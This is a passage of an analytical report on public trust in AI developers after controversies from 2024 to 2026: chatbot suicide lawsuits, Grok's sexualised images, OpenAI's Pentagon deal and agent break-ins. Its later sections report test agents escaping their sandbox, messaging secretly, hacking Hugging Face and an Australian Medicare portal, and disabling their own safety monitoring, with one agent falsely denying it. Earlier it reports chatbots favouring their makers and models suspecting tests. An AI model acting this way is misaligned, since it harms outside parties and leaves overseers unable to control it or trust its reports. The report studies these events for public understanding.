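Research on repairing trust in AI also tends to examine relationships other than the one between the public and a developer. In a doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University, Harris (2023) designed a laboratory experiment on how an AI teammate can regain a human colleague's trust. The colleague can see whether the machine improves, but most people learn about a developer's apology from the news and have no similar way to check it.

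Prissé and colleagues' experiment on imaginary AI companies is closer to the situation of a developer facing the public. They varied five features, each with a good, a middling and a bad version, which made 243 possible companies. Each participant rated 40, the first 13 as practice. Companies got higher ratings for clear explanations and attention to feedback. They also did better if they followed national or international rules rather than only their own, which fits White and Eiser's older finding that good news about a policy raises trust more than a single good event.

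However, none of these companies had failed at anything. Prissé and colleagues think that performance mattered little because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their needs. After a serious accident, fewer people would assume that, and people might care much more about error rates. The study also counted transparency as part of a company's ability, so its results do not show that integrity matters more than competence. The results are consistent with the argument about apologies but do not test it.

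More direct evidence supports human oversight, at least as a way to limit spillover. In another of Longoni's studies, 304 people read about a state whose algorithm or employee had miscalculated disability benefits. Those who read about the algorithm rated the likelihood that another algorithm would make mistakes at 5.39 out of 7. When a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help, the rating was 4.30, slightly below the 4.60 for a person working alone. Developers can provide this oversight more easily for medical software than for a chatbot with millions of users.

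### Answers given within minutes

Nearly all of these studies measured first reactions. Nikolova and Angrisani's survey took about four minutes, and most of Longoni's online participants earned around 35 cents for reading a text and answering a few questions. Neither team questioned the same people again later, nor did Manoli and colleagues. If an effect faded by the following week, these experiments would not have detected the change.

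The scenarios are also artificial. Longoni and colleagues used real news reports, but half the participants read a version that replaced the algorithm with a person. Manoli's saboteur was invented.

Some of these limits can exaggerate the effect of a controversy, and others can understate it. Participants had to read the story, whereas many people never hear about a real scandal or soon forget it. But a real scandal can stay in the news for months, with new documents and lawsuits, which one short text cannot reproduce. The experiments are better evidence of how people connect one AI failure with another than of how strong the connection is or how long it lasts.

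### What chatbots say about their makers

People who missed a scandal may later ask about it using a chatbot made by the company involved. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether this affects the answer. They asked 21 models, three from each of seven AI companies, about 206 negative news stories involving those companies. Their questions, built from 25 templates, covered points such as whether the story was accurate and what it implied about the company. Other AI models then scored how favourable the answers were, without being told which model had written them.

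A simple average would be misleading, because some models are kinder about everyone and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore separated these influences:

score = overall average + model + story + judge + question + θ × own + error

Here "own" is +½ if the story is about the model's maker and −½ if it is about another company. The number θ measures how much more favourably a company's models treat its own controversies than other companies', after allowing for everything else. It would be 1 if the models were completely favourable about their maker and completely unfavourable about every other company.

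| Company | θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four companies' models clearly favoured their makers, and the other three showed no such bias. In one of the most extreme answers, xAI's Grok discussed a report that it had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Grok called this a "transient reasoning quirk" and counted xAI's response in the company's favour.

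The cause of the bias is unknown. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might train its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by training them on its own staff's documents. A model might also develop the tendency without anyone at the company encouraging it. If the public learned that a company had created the bias deliberately, the bias would itself look like an integrity failure, especially since all four companies have publicly committed to some form of fairness or neutrality.

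At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least biased. This may be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper say it could also be a coincidence. At least 23 answers from two Claude models raised the possibility of a test, mostly by suggesting that a story too recent for their training data was fabricated.

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the average bias is small, and a user reading one answer would be unlikely to notice it. But a popular chatbot repeats the same slant in millions of private conversations, whereas newspaper readers can compare one paper's coverage with another's. Someone who relies on one chatbot could end up thinking slightly better of its maker, or slightly worse of its rivals, than the facts justify. The measure is relative, so it cannot separate leniency towards the maker from harshness towards everyone else.

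Finke and Casper did not show the answers to members of the public, so the effect on trust is still unmeasured. They recommend that developers train models to disclose the conflict of interest, as Claude already did in a small fraction of its answers. Disclosure would at least give users a reason to check another source.

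## Companion chatbots and sexualised images, 2024 to 2026

Lawsuits over young people's suicides have kept Character.AI and OpenAI in the news since October 2024, far longer than any of the trust experiments followed its participants. Another scandal began at the end of 2025, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress strangers in photographs. Those affected included parents who had lost a child and women who recognised themselves in the pictures, whereas most earlier chatbot failures had embarrassed the developer or offended users.

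### The Garcia case against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented personalities, most of them created by other users. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded it in 2021. Investors valued it at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, before it had any revenue, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Both founders returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

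On 22 October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. Garcia alleged that the app was a defective product and had caused his death.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, ruled out all her claims, and that the app was not legally a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. These arguments also mattered for other families, because if a chatbot's words are protected speech, it is very hard to sue over them, and if the app is not a product, the strict rules on defective products do not apply.

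Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead on 20 May 2025. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app developer's summary of court records, the app counted as a product for complaints about its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for complaints about ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling allowed Garcia to try to prove her allegations but did not decide whether they were true.

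The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the judge had to decide the question about speech, which remains open. Garcia permanently withdrew the case on 15 October, and at least three other families' suits against the company ended in the same month. The settlement terms are not in the court records. As of late October, according to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

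Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and is looking for a buyer. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits probably contributed, but the company had also lost its founders and dozens of other staff to Google, struggled to make money, and closed its main feature to teenagers.

Character.ai also still faced a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that a newly unredacted version of the complaint describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users, some of them children, to harm themselves. Oberoi could not get the app to do this in October 2026, which is consistent with the company's claim to have added safeguards but is not evidence of what the app did in 2025.

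### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), describe the case as the first wrongful death lawsuit against the company. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model Adam was using, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

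The family also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). In its complaint, the family contrasts this with requests for copyrighted material, which OpenAI does block, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If a jury accepted these claims, they would call into question OpenAI's integrity as well as its competence, since the company would have known of the danger and had a way to reduce it.

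OpenAI presented the problem as one of competence. In a blog post on the day of the lawsuit, it said its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and listed improvements it was working on. In its reply to the court that November, it denied causing Adam's death. It said he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the company's terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

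Other families also sued OpenAI. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge brought together 13 cases, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to a local report, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose son Mathias died at 15. Habib told the broadcaster KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

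Under this arrangement, one judge handles the evidence and legal questions that the cases share, but each family keeps its own claim, so a weak claim cannot cause the others to fail the way it did in Andrew Prismall's lawsuit on behalf of the Royal Free's patients.

State governments have taken a different legal approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse the company of promising safety, especially to parents, while selling a harmful product. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A case about misleading promises may be easier to win than one about a death, because the state does not have to prove what caused a particular suicide.

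The states cite OpenAI's own efforts to look trustworthy as evidence against it. These include its origins as a non-profit, a pledge the states say it broke to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the age ratings it claimed for its app. A safety promise may win a developer trust at first, but critics can later judge the company against it. No court had ruled on the states' claims by late October.

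### What the companies changed, and when

Both companies made their main changes for young users after someone had sued them.

| Date | Legal pressure | Company's move |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI on the 22nd | Character.AI announces new safety measures the same day |
| December 2024 | Two parents in Texas sue Character.AI on the 9th | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers on the 12th |
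| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI on the 26th | OpenAI lists planned safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry on the 11th | OpenAI launches parental controls on the 29th |
| October 2025 | California's governor signs a companion chatbot law on the 13th | Character.AI announces on the 29th that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect on the 1st | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages on the 20th |

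Neither company could have built a new model or a set of parental controls in a few days, so some of this work must have begun earlier. But the pattern is too regular to be a coincidence, and Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators when it announced its most drastic step, a ban on open-ended chats for minors, a year after Garcia's lawsuit.

OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set quiet hours and receive a warning if the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls are weakened by the teenager's ability to disconnect the accounts, although OpenAI tells the parent when this happens. OpenAI also estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, which is meant to catch minors who have not given their real age. Adults mistaken for teenagers can prove their age.

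The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded that seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and xAI, explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited the harm to children. The agency was using its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law.

California's law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, much as they can under Illinois's law on face scans. New York had passed a narrower law earlier in 2025, and it took effect that November.

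On the day he signed California's law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred minors from using companion chatbots if harmful behaviour was foreseeable. He said the bill might amount to a total ban for minors.

### Grok's edited photographs

In late December 2025, xAI's social network, X, made it easy to edit a photograph by asking Grok. Users could edit pictures that other people had posted, and the results often appeared publicly below the originals. Many users asked Grok to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes.

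Computer Weekly (2026) reports that the research group AI Forensics looked at images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a campaign group's estimate, based on a sample, of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

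X first put the responsibility on its users. In early January, its safety account said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech. On 9 January, X limited the tool to paying subscribers, who could still use it to make sexualised images from photographs of other people.

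Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the Philippines did so a few days later. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. The three countries lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after receiving assurances from the company.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform despite the new limits.

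This seems to have been more than a competence failure. xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for making videos, and Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess its service's risks every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed or never built the necessary safeguards because it wanted speed and edginess. Microsoft, by contrast, had apologised for Tay within days.

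### Investigations, offences and the EU ban

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to respond, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. When X announced its new limits, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open.

Ofcom's investigation into X was still open in December. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties over illegal content. Ofcom had found that accounts without a confirmed age could reach some pornography on X, and the company fixed this. The fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, on which Ofcom has published no findings. Ofcom could eventually fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

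The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December. In January or February, the British and Irish data protection regulators, French prosecutors and California's attorney general also began inquiries or extended existing ones to cover Grok.

Ofcom can act against X because X is a social network, but it has limited powers over standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The same image might therefore fall outside the rules if someone made it with a standalone chatbot and never posted it.

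Lawmakers changed the rules faster than regulators enforced them, although some of the changes were under way before the Grok scandal. In 2025 the British Parliament approved an offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent, and ministers brought it into force in February 2026, after the scandal. Britain and the United States now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, as Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted and Ignored*. The American law dates from May 2025, before the scandal.

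The EU went further and banned AI systems made for creating child abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent, along with systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making either kind, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*. The safeguards requirement matters most for Grok, which has many other uses and so might fall outside a ban limited to purpose-built tools. British commentators had raised this problem with their own government's plan to ban nudification tools, Burton reports in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*.

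The scandal that led to the EU ban is a good example of what Birkland calls a focusing event. In November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed a law to simplify the AI Act. The European Parliament fought for the ban, and negotiators added it to that law. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) points out that the law also loosened the AI Act by giving companies up to 16 more months to meet the rules for high-risk AI.

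The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. In its first days, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban, since it had yet to enforce the existing rules against X.

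### Do visible victims explain the speed?

Authorities may have responded quickly because they care more about victims they can picture, especially children, than about how technically serious a failure is. The timing of the main cases gives this explanation some support.

| Controversy | When it became widely known | First major ruling, ban or law | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Free patient records | April 2016 | ICO ruling, July 2017 | 14 months |
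| Biased facial analysis | February 2018 | San Francisco's ban, May 2019 | 15 months |
| Clearview AI's face database | January 2020 | Ruling by Canada's privacy commissioners, February 2021 | 13 months |
| Companion chatbots and suicide | October 2024 | New York's law, May 2025 | 7 months |
| Grok's sexualised images | January 2026 | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, January 2026 | Under 2 weeks |

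The response was fastest in the two cases involving children, but the table compares different kinds of action. A government can block a chatbot within days, while a regulator usually needs longer to prove a violation. The EU signed its ban in July 2026, six months after the scandal, partly because it could add the clause to a bill already in progress. Regulatory enforcement over Grok has not been unusually fast. Ofcom has been investigating X for almost 11 months without a provisional decision, and the ICO ruled on the Royal Free 14 months after the first news report.

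A better test is to compare similar faults with different victims. Bing's chatbot became hostile in long conversations in 2023, and no legislature passed a law about it. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could also fail in long conversations. This time a teenager had died, and OpenAI faced lawsuits, a federal inquiry and new state laws. The technical problems were not identical, and ChatGPT had far more users than Bing's chatbot, but the responses differed much more than the faults did.

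Risk to children, though, seems to matter more than a visible victim in prompting authorities to act. Italy acted against Replika in 2023 partly to protect minors, without any reported death. Elaine Herzberg's name and photograph were in the news around the world after the Uber crash, but the authorities did not ban driverless cars.

The law also made a difference. Images of child abuse were illegal long before Grok, so nobody had to argue about whether the harm was real. In the Royal Free case, by contrast, lawyers disagreed about whether testing an app counted as patient care. Ofcom's powers over illegal content took effect only in March 2025, so a similar scandal two years earlier would probably have brought a slower official response in Britain.

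The fame of the company matters too. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. They argue that most of this harm comes from small sites, often based offshore. These sites harmed real people, as Grok did, but had operated for years without provoking anything like the reaction to Grok, which belongs to one of the best-known businessmen in the world.

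## OpenAI's Pentagon deal and the agent break-ins of 2026

Families were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers when, in February 2026, the company agreed to let the American military use its models on classified networks. Many ChatGPT users deleted the app in protest. In July OpenAI admitted that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, had broken into another company's systems.

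### The deal Anthropic refused

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted the company to allow "all lawful purposes" for its models. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the terms.

On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users accused OpenAI of opportunism because Altman had supported Anthropic's stand shortly before.

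OpenAI's contract also allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI nevertheless claimed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the contract had stronger safeguards than Anthropic's old one. The military would reach the models only through the cloud, OpenAI would run its own safety software, and staff with security clearance would be involved. The company named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

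The contract's wording was weaker than the red lines. It barred the models from independently directing weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to allow monitoring with some constraints. OpenAI replied that the contract holds the government to today's laws even if they later change, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself.

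On 2 March, three days after the announcement, OpenAI published new terms. They prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, and require a separate agreement for intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," Altman wrote, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

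OpenAI presented the new terms as a clarification, but the protest almost certainly led it to issue them sooner. DeepMind took more than six months to replace its Royal Free contract after the *New Scientist* report. Unlike the Royal Free's patients, OpenAI's users could switch to a competitor in a few minutes.

### How many people left ChatGPT

The number in the headlines came from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from Friday to Saturday 28 February, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month.

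A 295% rise means that about four times as many people deleted the ChatGPT app on Saturday as on Friday. Lee does not give the number of uninstalls, and the share of users who left cannot be calculated from the percentage alone. If one user in 2,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, for example, a 295% rise would bring that to about one in 500, but the actual share could be larger or smaller.

Usage figures suggest a modest loss. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but Lee puts them only 2% below their level on 23 February. Sunday's visits to the website were 17% below those on Monday 23 February, though part of that drop may just be the weekend. Worldwide, the app's daily users rose by 3% on 2 March.

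American downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, when the app reached first place in Apple's US app store. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by Monday it was the most popular app across all types of phone in the United States. That day Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large.

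These outside estimates do not always agree. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's American downloads fell by 5% on Sunday 1 March. Digiday's *In graphic detail* quotes Similarweb, which estimated that the app's downloads rose by nearly 4% that day.

The protest also added to trends that were already under way. Claude had been climbing the rankings since January, helped by Super Bowl adverts that mocked OpenAI's plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. Digiday reports that between August 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT's share of the American market among seven leading chatbot apps fell from 57% to 42%, while Gemini's rose from 13% to 25%. A further fall in ChatGPT's share later in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting boycott.

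Sensor Tower's uninstall figures stop on 3 March, when the daily average since the deal was still three times that of the previous month. They do not measure how many people reinstalled the app. Corporate customers seem to have been less bothered. In March, 84% of organisations that paid for generative AI used OpenAI, down 2% from 2025, according to purchasing data from the finance company Ramp. In Morning Consult's polling that spring, more Americans trusted OpenAI than distrusted it. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

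People objected to OpenAI's values, as with Palantir in Britain, rather than to any malfunction in its models. Some protesters also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group that supports Trump. Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal in CSET's sense, because the company gave up a large contract. But in the same week Anthropic dropped a firm pledge to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not guarantee their safety. Digiday suggests that the public was responding to the visible dispute rather than to the details of the companies' policies. If so, people came to trust Anthropic more in the same week that it weakened one reason to trust it.

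### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The break-in happened during an internal test, so it was not strictly a deployment controversy, but the public criticism was at least as strong.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it uses for public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some then attacked Hugging Face in search of material that would help them pass the test, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model the company did not intend to release. OpenAI says its own customers'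 data was not affected.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, which did not improve their scores. The test encouraged such persistence because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

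Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had received warnings of the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the outage had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI discovered the wider problem on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

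On this account it was a competence failure of a kind fairly ordinary in large organisations, in which one team did not know what another had seen. OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. That may be true, but it also directs attention away from the company and towards the technology. In the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, people generalised more from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's. A public that accepted OpenAI's description might therefore think a little better of OpenAI and a little worse of its rivals.

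Other developers acted as if they expected to suffer for the attack. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within days, dozens of companies formed an alliance or signed an open letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's models were closed, so open-weight developers had nothing to do with the attack. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to detect the intrusion after a closed model refused to help. But open models were only a few months behind OpenAI's, and the companies feared that the government would restrict open models to prevent another attack.

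The break-in also exposes a gap in the case for iterative deployment. OpenAI had not released the model that harmed outsiders, so holding a model back protects the public only if the developer can also contain it.

### The late warning to Australia

OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases and found one from before the Hugging Face attack. In June, an internal agent researching medical spending had failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

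Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September after a phone call with Altman. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government. The dates differ sharply from those of the Hugging Face case.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | From 11 July | 19 June, Australian time |
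| OpenAI had identified it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The public heard of the break-in | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from Albanese |

OpenAI took 83 days to warn Australia about the Medicare breach. For up to 54 of those days it may not have known about the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of agents' test and training runs. That part of the delay was a failure of monitoring. The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team had already recorded the incident. These dates come mostly from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, which *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out day by day.

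OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 am to an email address for public tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it, so Australia was responsible for some of the delay. The government's inquiry will examine why its security agencies missed the intrusion and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

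OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack within two days of detecting suspicious activity, after Hugging Face had already gone public. It took at least four weeks to disclose the Australian break-in, which nobody outside the company knew about. The difference looks bad, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Hugging Face attack was much more urgent. OpenAI may also have had more to check in the Australian case, since Hollingworth's *Breached!* (2026) reported that three other government systems there might have been compromised.

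The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and compared the portal's security to a low fence. Even so, the government set up a taskforce, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI reported the breach itself, so it would be unfair to call this a cover-up, but its month of silence about a minor intrusion led to a quarrel between a head of government and a chief executive. Slovic's findings suggest that the delay could damage trust more than the intrusion.

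### Lawsuits, investigations and bills

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's own account of what its staff saw in May could help the state, but staff who saw an agent leave messages did not necessarily foresee an attack on another company.

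Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Anthropic was included because it had also disclosed that its agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the law is strictest once a model is on sale and may not apply to the tests in which these agents escaped.

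Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to outsiders.

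Approval before release would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing what went wrong, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The break-ins may work as a focusing event for these bills, but Congress was under other pressure too. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and leading AI companies themselves called for a slowdown.

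### OpenAI's disclosures and three dismissals

In mid-September, shortly before Albanese's announcement, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation or evade oversight. By 16 October it had published 19 such cases, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two newer cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

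Research on trust suggests that such a framework could either raise or lower trust. It is a standing rule and a form of openness, and both tend to raise trust. But it also produces a steady supply of news about specific bad events, which tends to lower trust the most. A company that published nothing might look safer than OpenAI even if it were less safe.

OpenAI had also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face attack. Their report was 91 pages long, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI restricted them to the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the following week, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network, and the warning signs in May.

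In November, OpenAI went further and made agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says they will publish independently, although the company sets the scope with each, can redact confidential information and can ask for delays. Anthropic had given six METR staff similar access a month earlier. These assessors have more access than DeepMind's review panel appears to have had, but they too can stay only as long as the company they assess is willing to have them.

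Between the break-ins and these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It announced on 9 October that they had committed a "breach of trust", and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or with speaking out.

The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

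Both accounts could be partly true. The employees may have broken a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern, and OpenAI may have enforced a real rule selectively. Outsiders cannot tell to what extent either happened without seeing the messages. The break-ins raised doubts about whether OpenAI could control its models. The dispute over the dismissals matters for trust because it also raised doubts about the company's integrity, specifically whether it wanted outsiders to know what its staff knew.

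### Two polls that seem to disagree

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. It also reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March. Each survey had a margin of error of three points, so the rise since August could be due to chance.

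The poll ended four days before Albanese made the Medicare breach public, so it cannot measure any reaction to that news. It came two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, during the debate about a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed. The 73% figure may reflect the disclosure, the debate, or a worry people had held for years.

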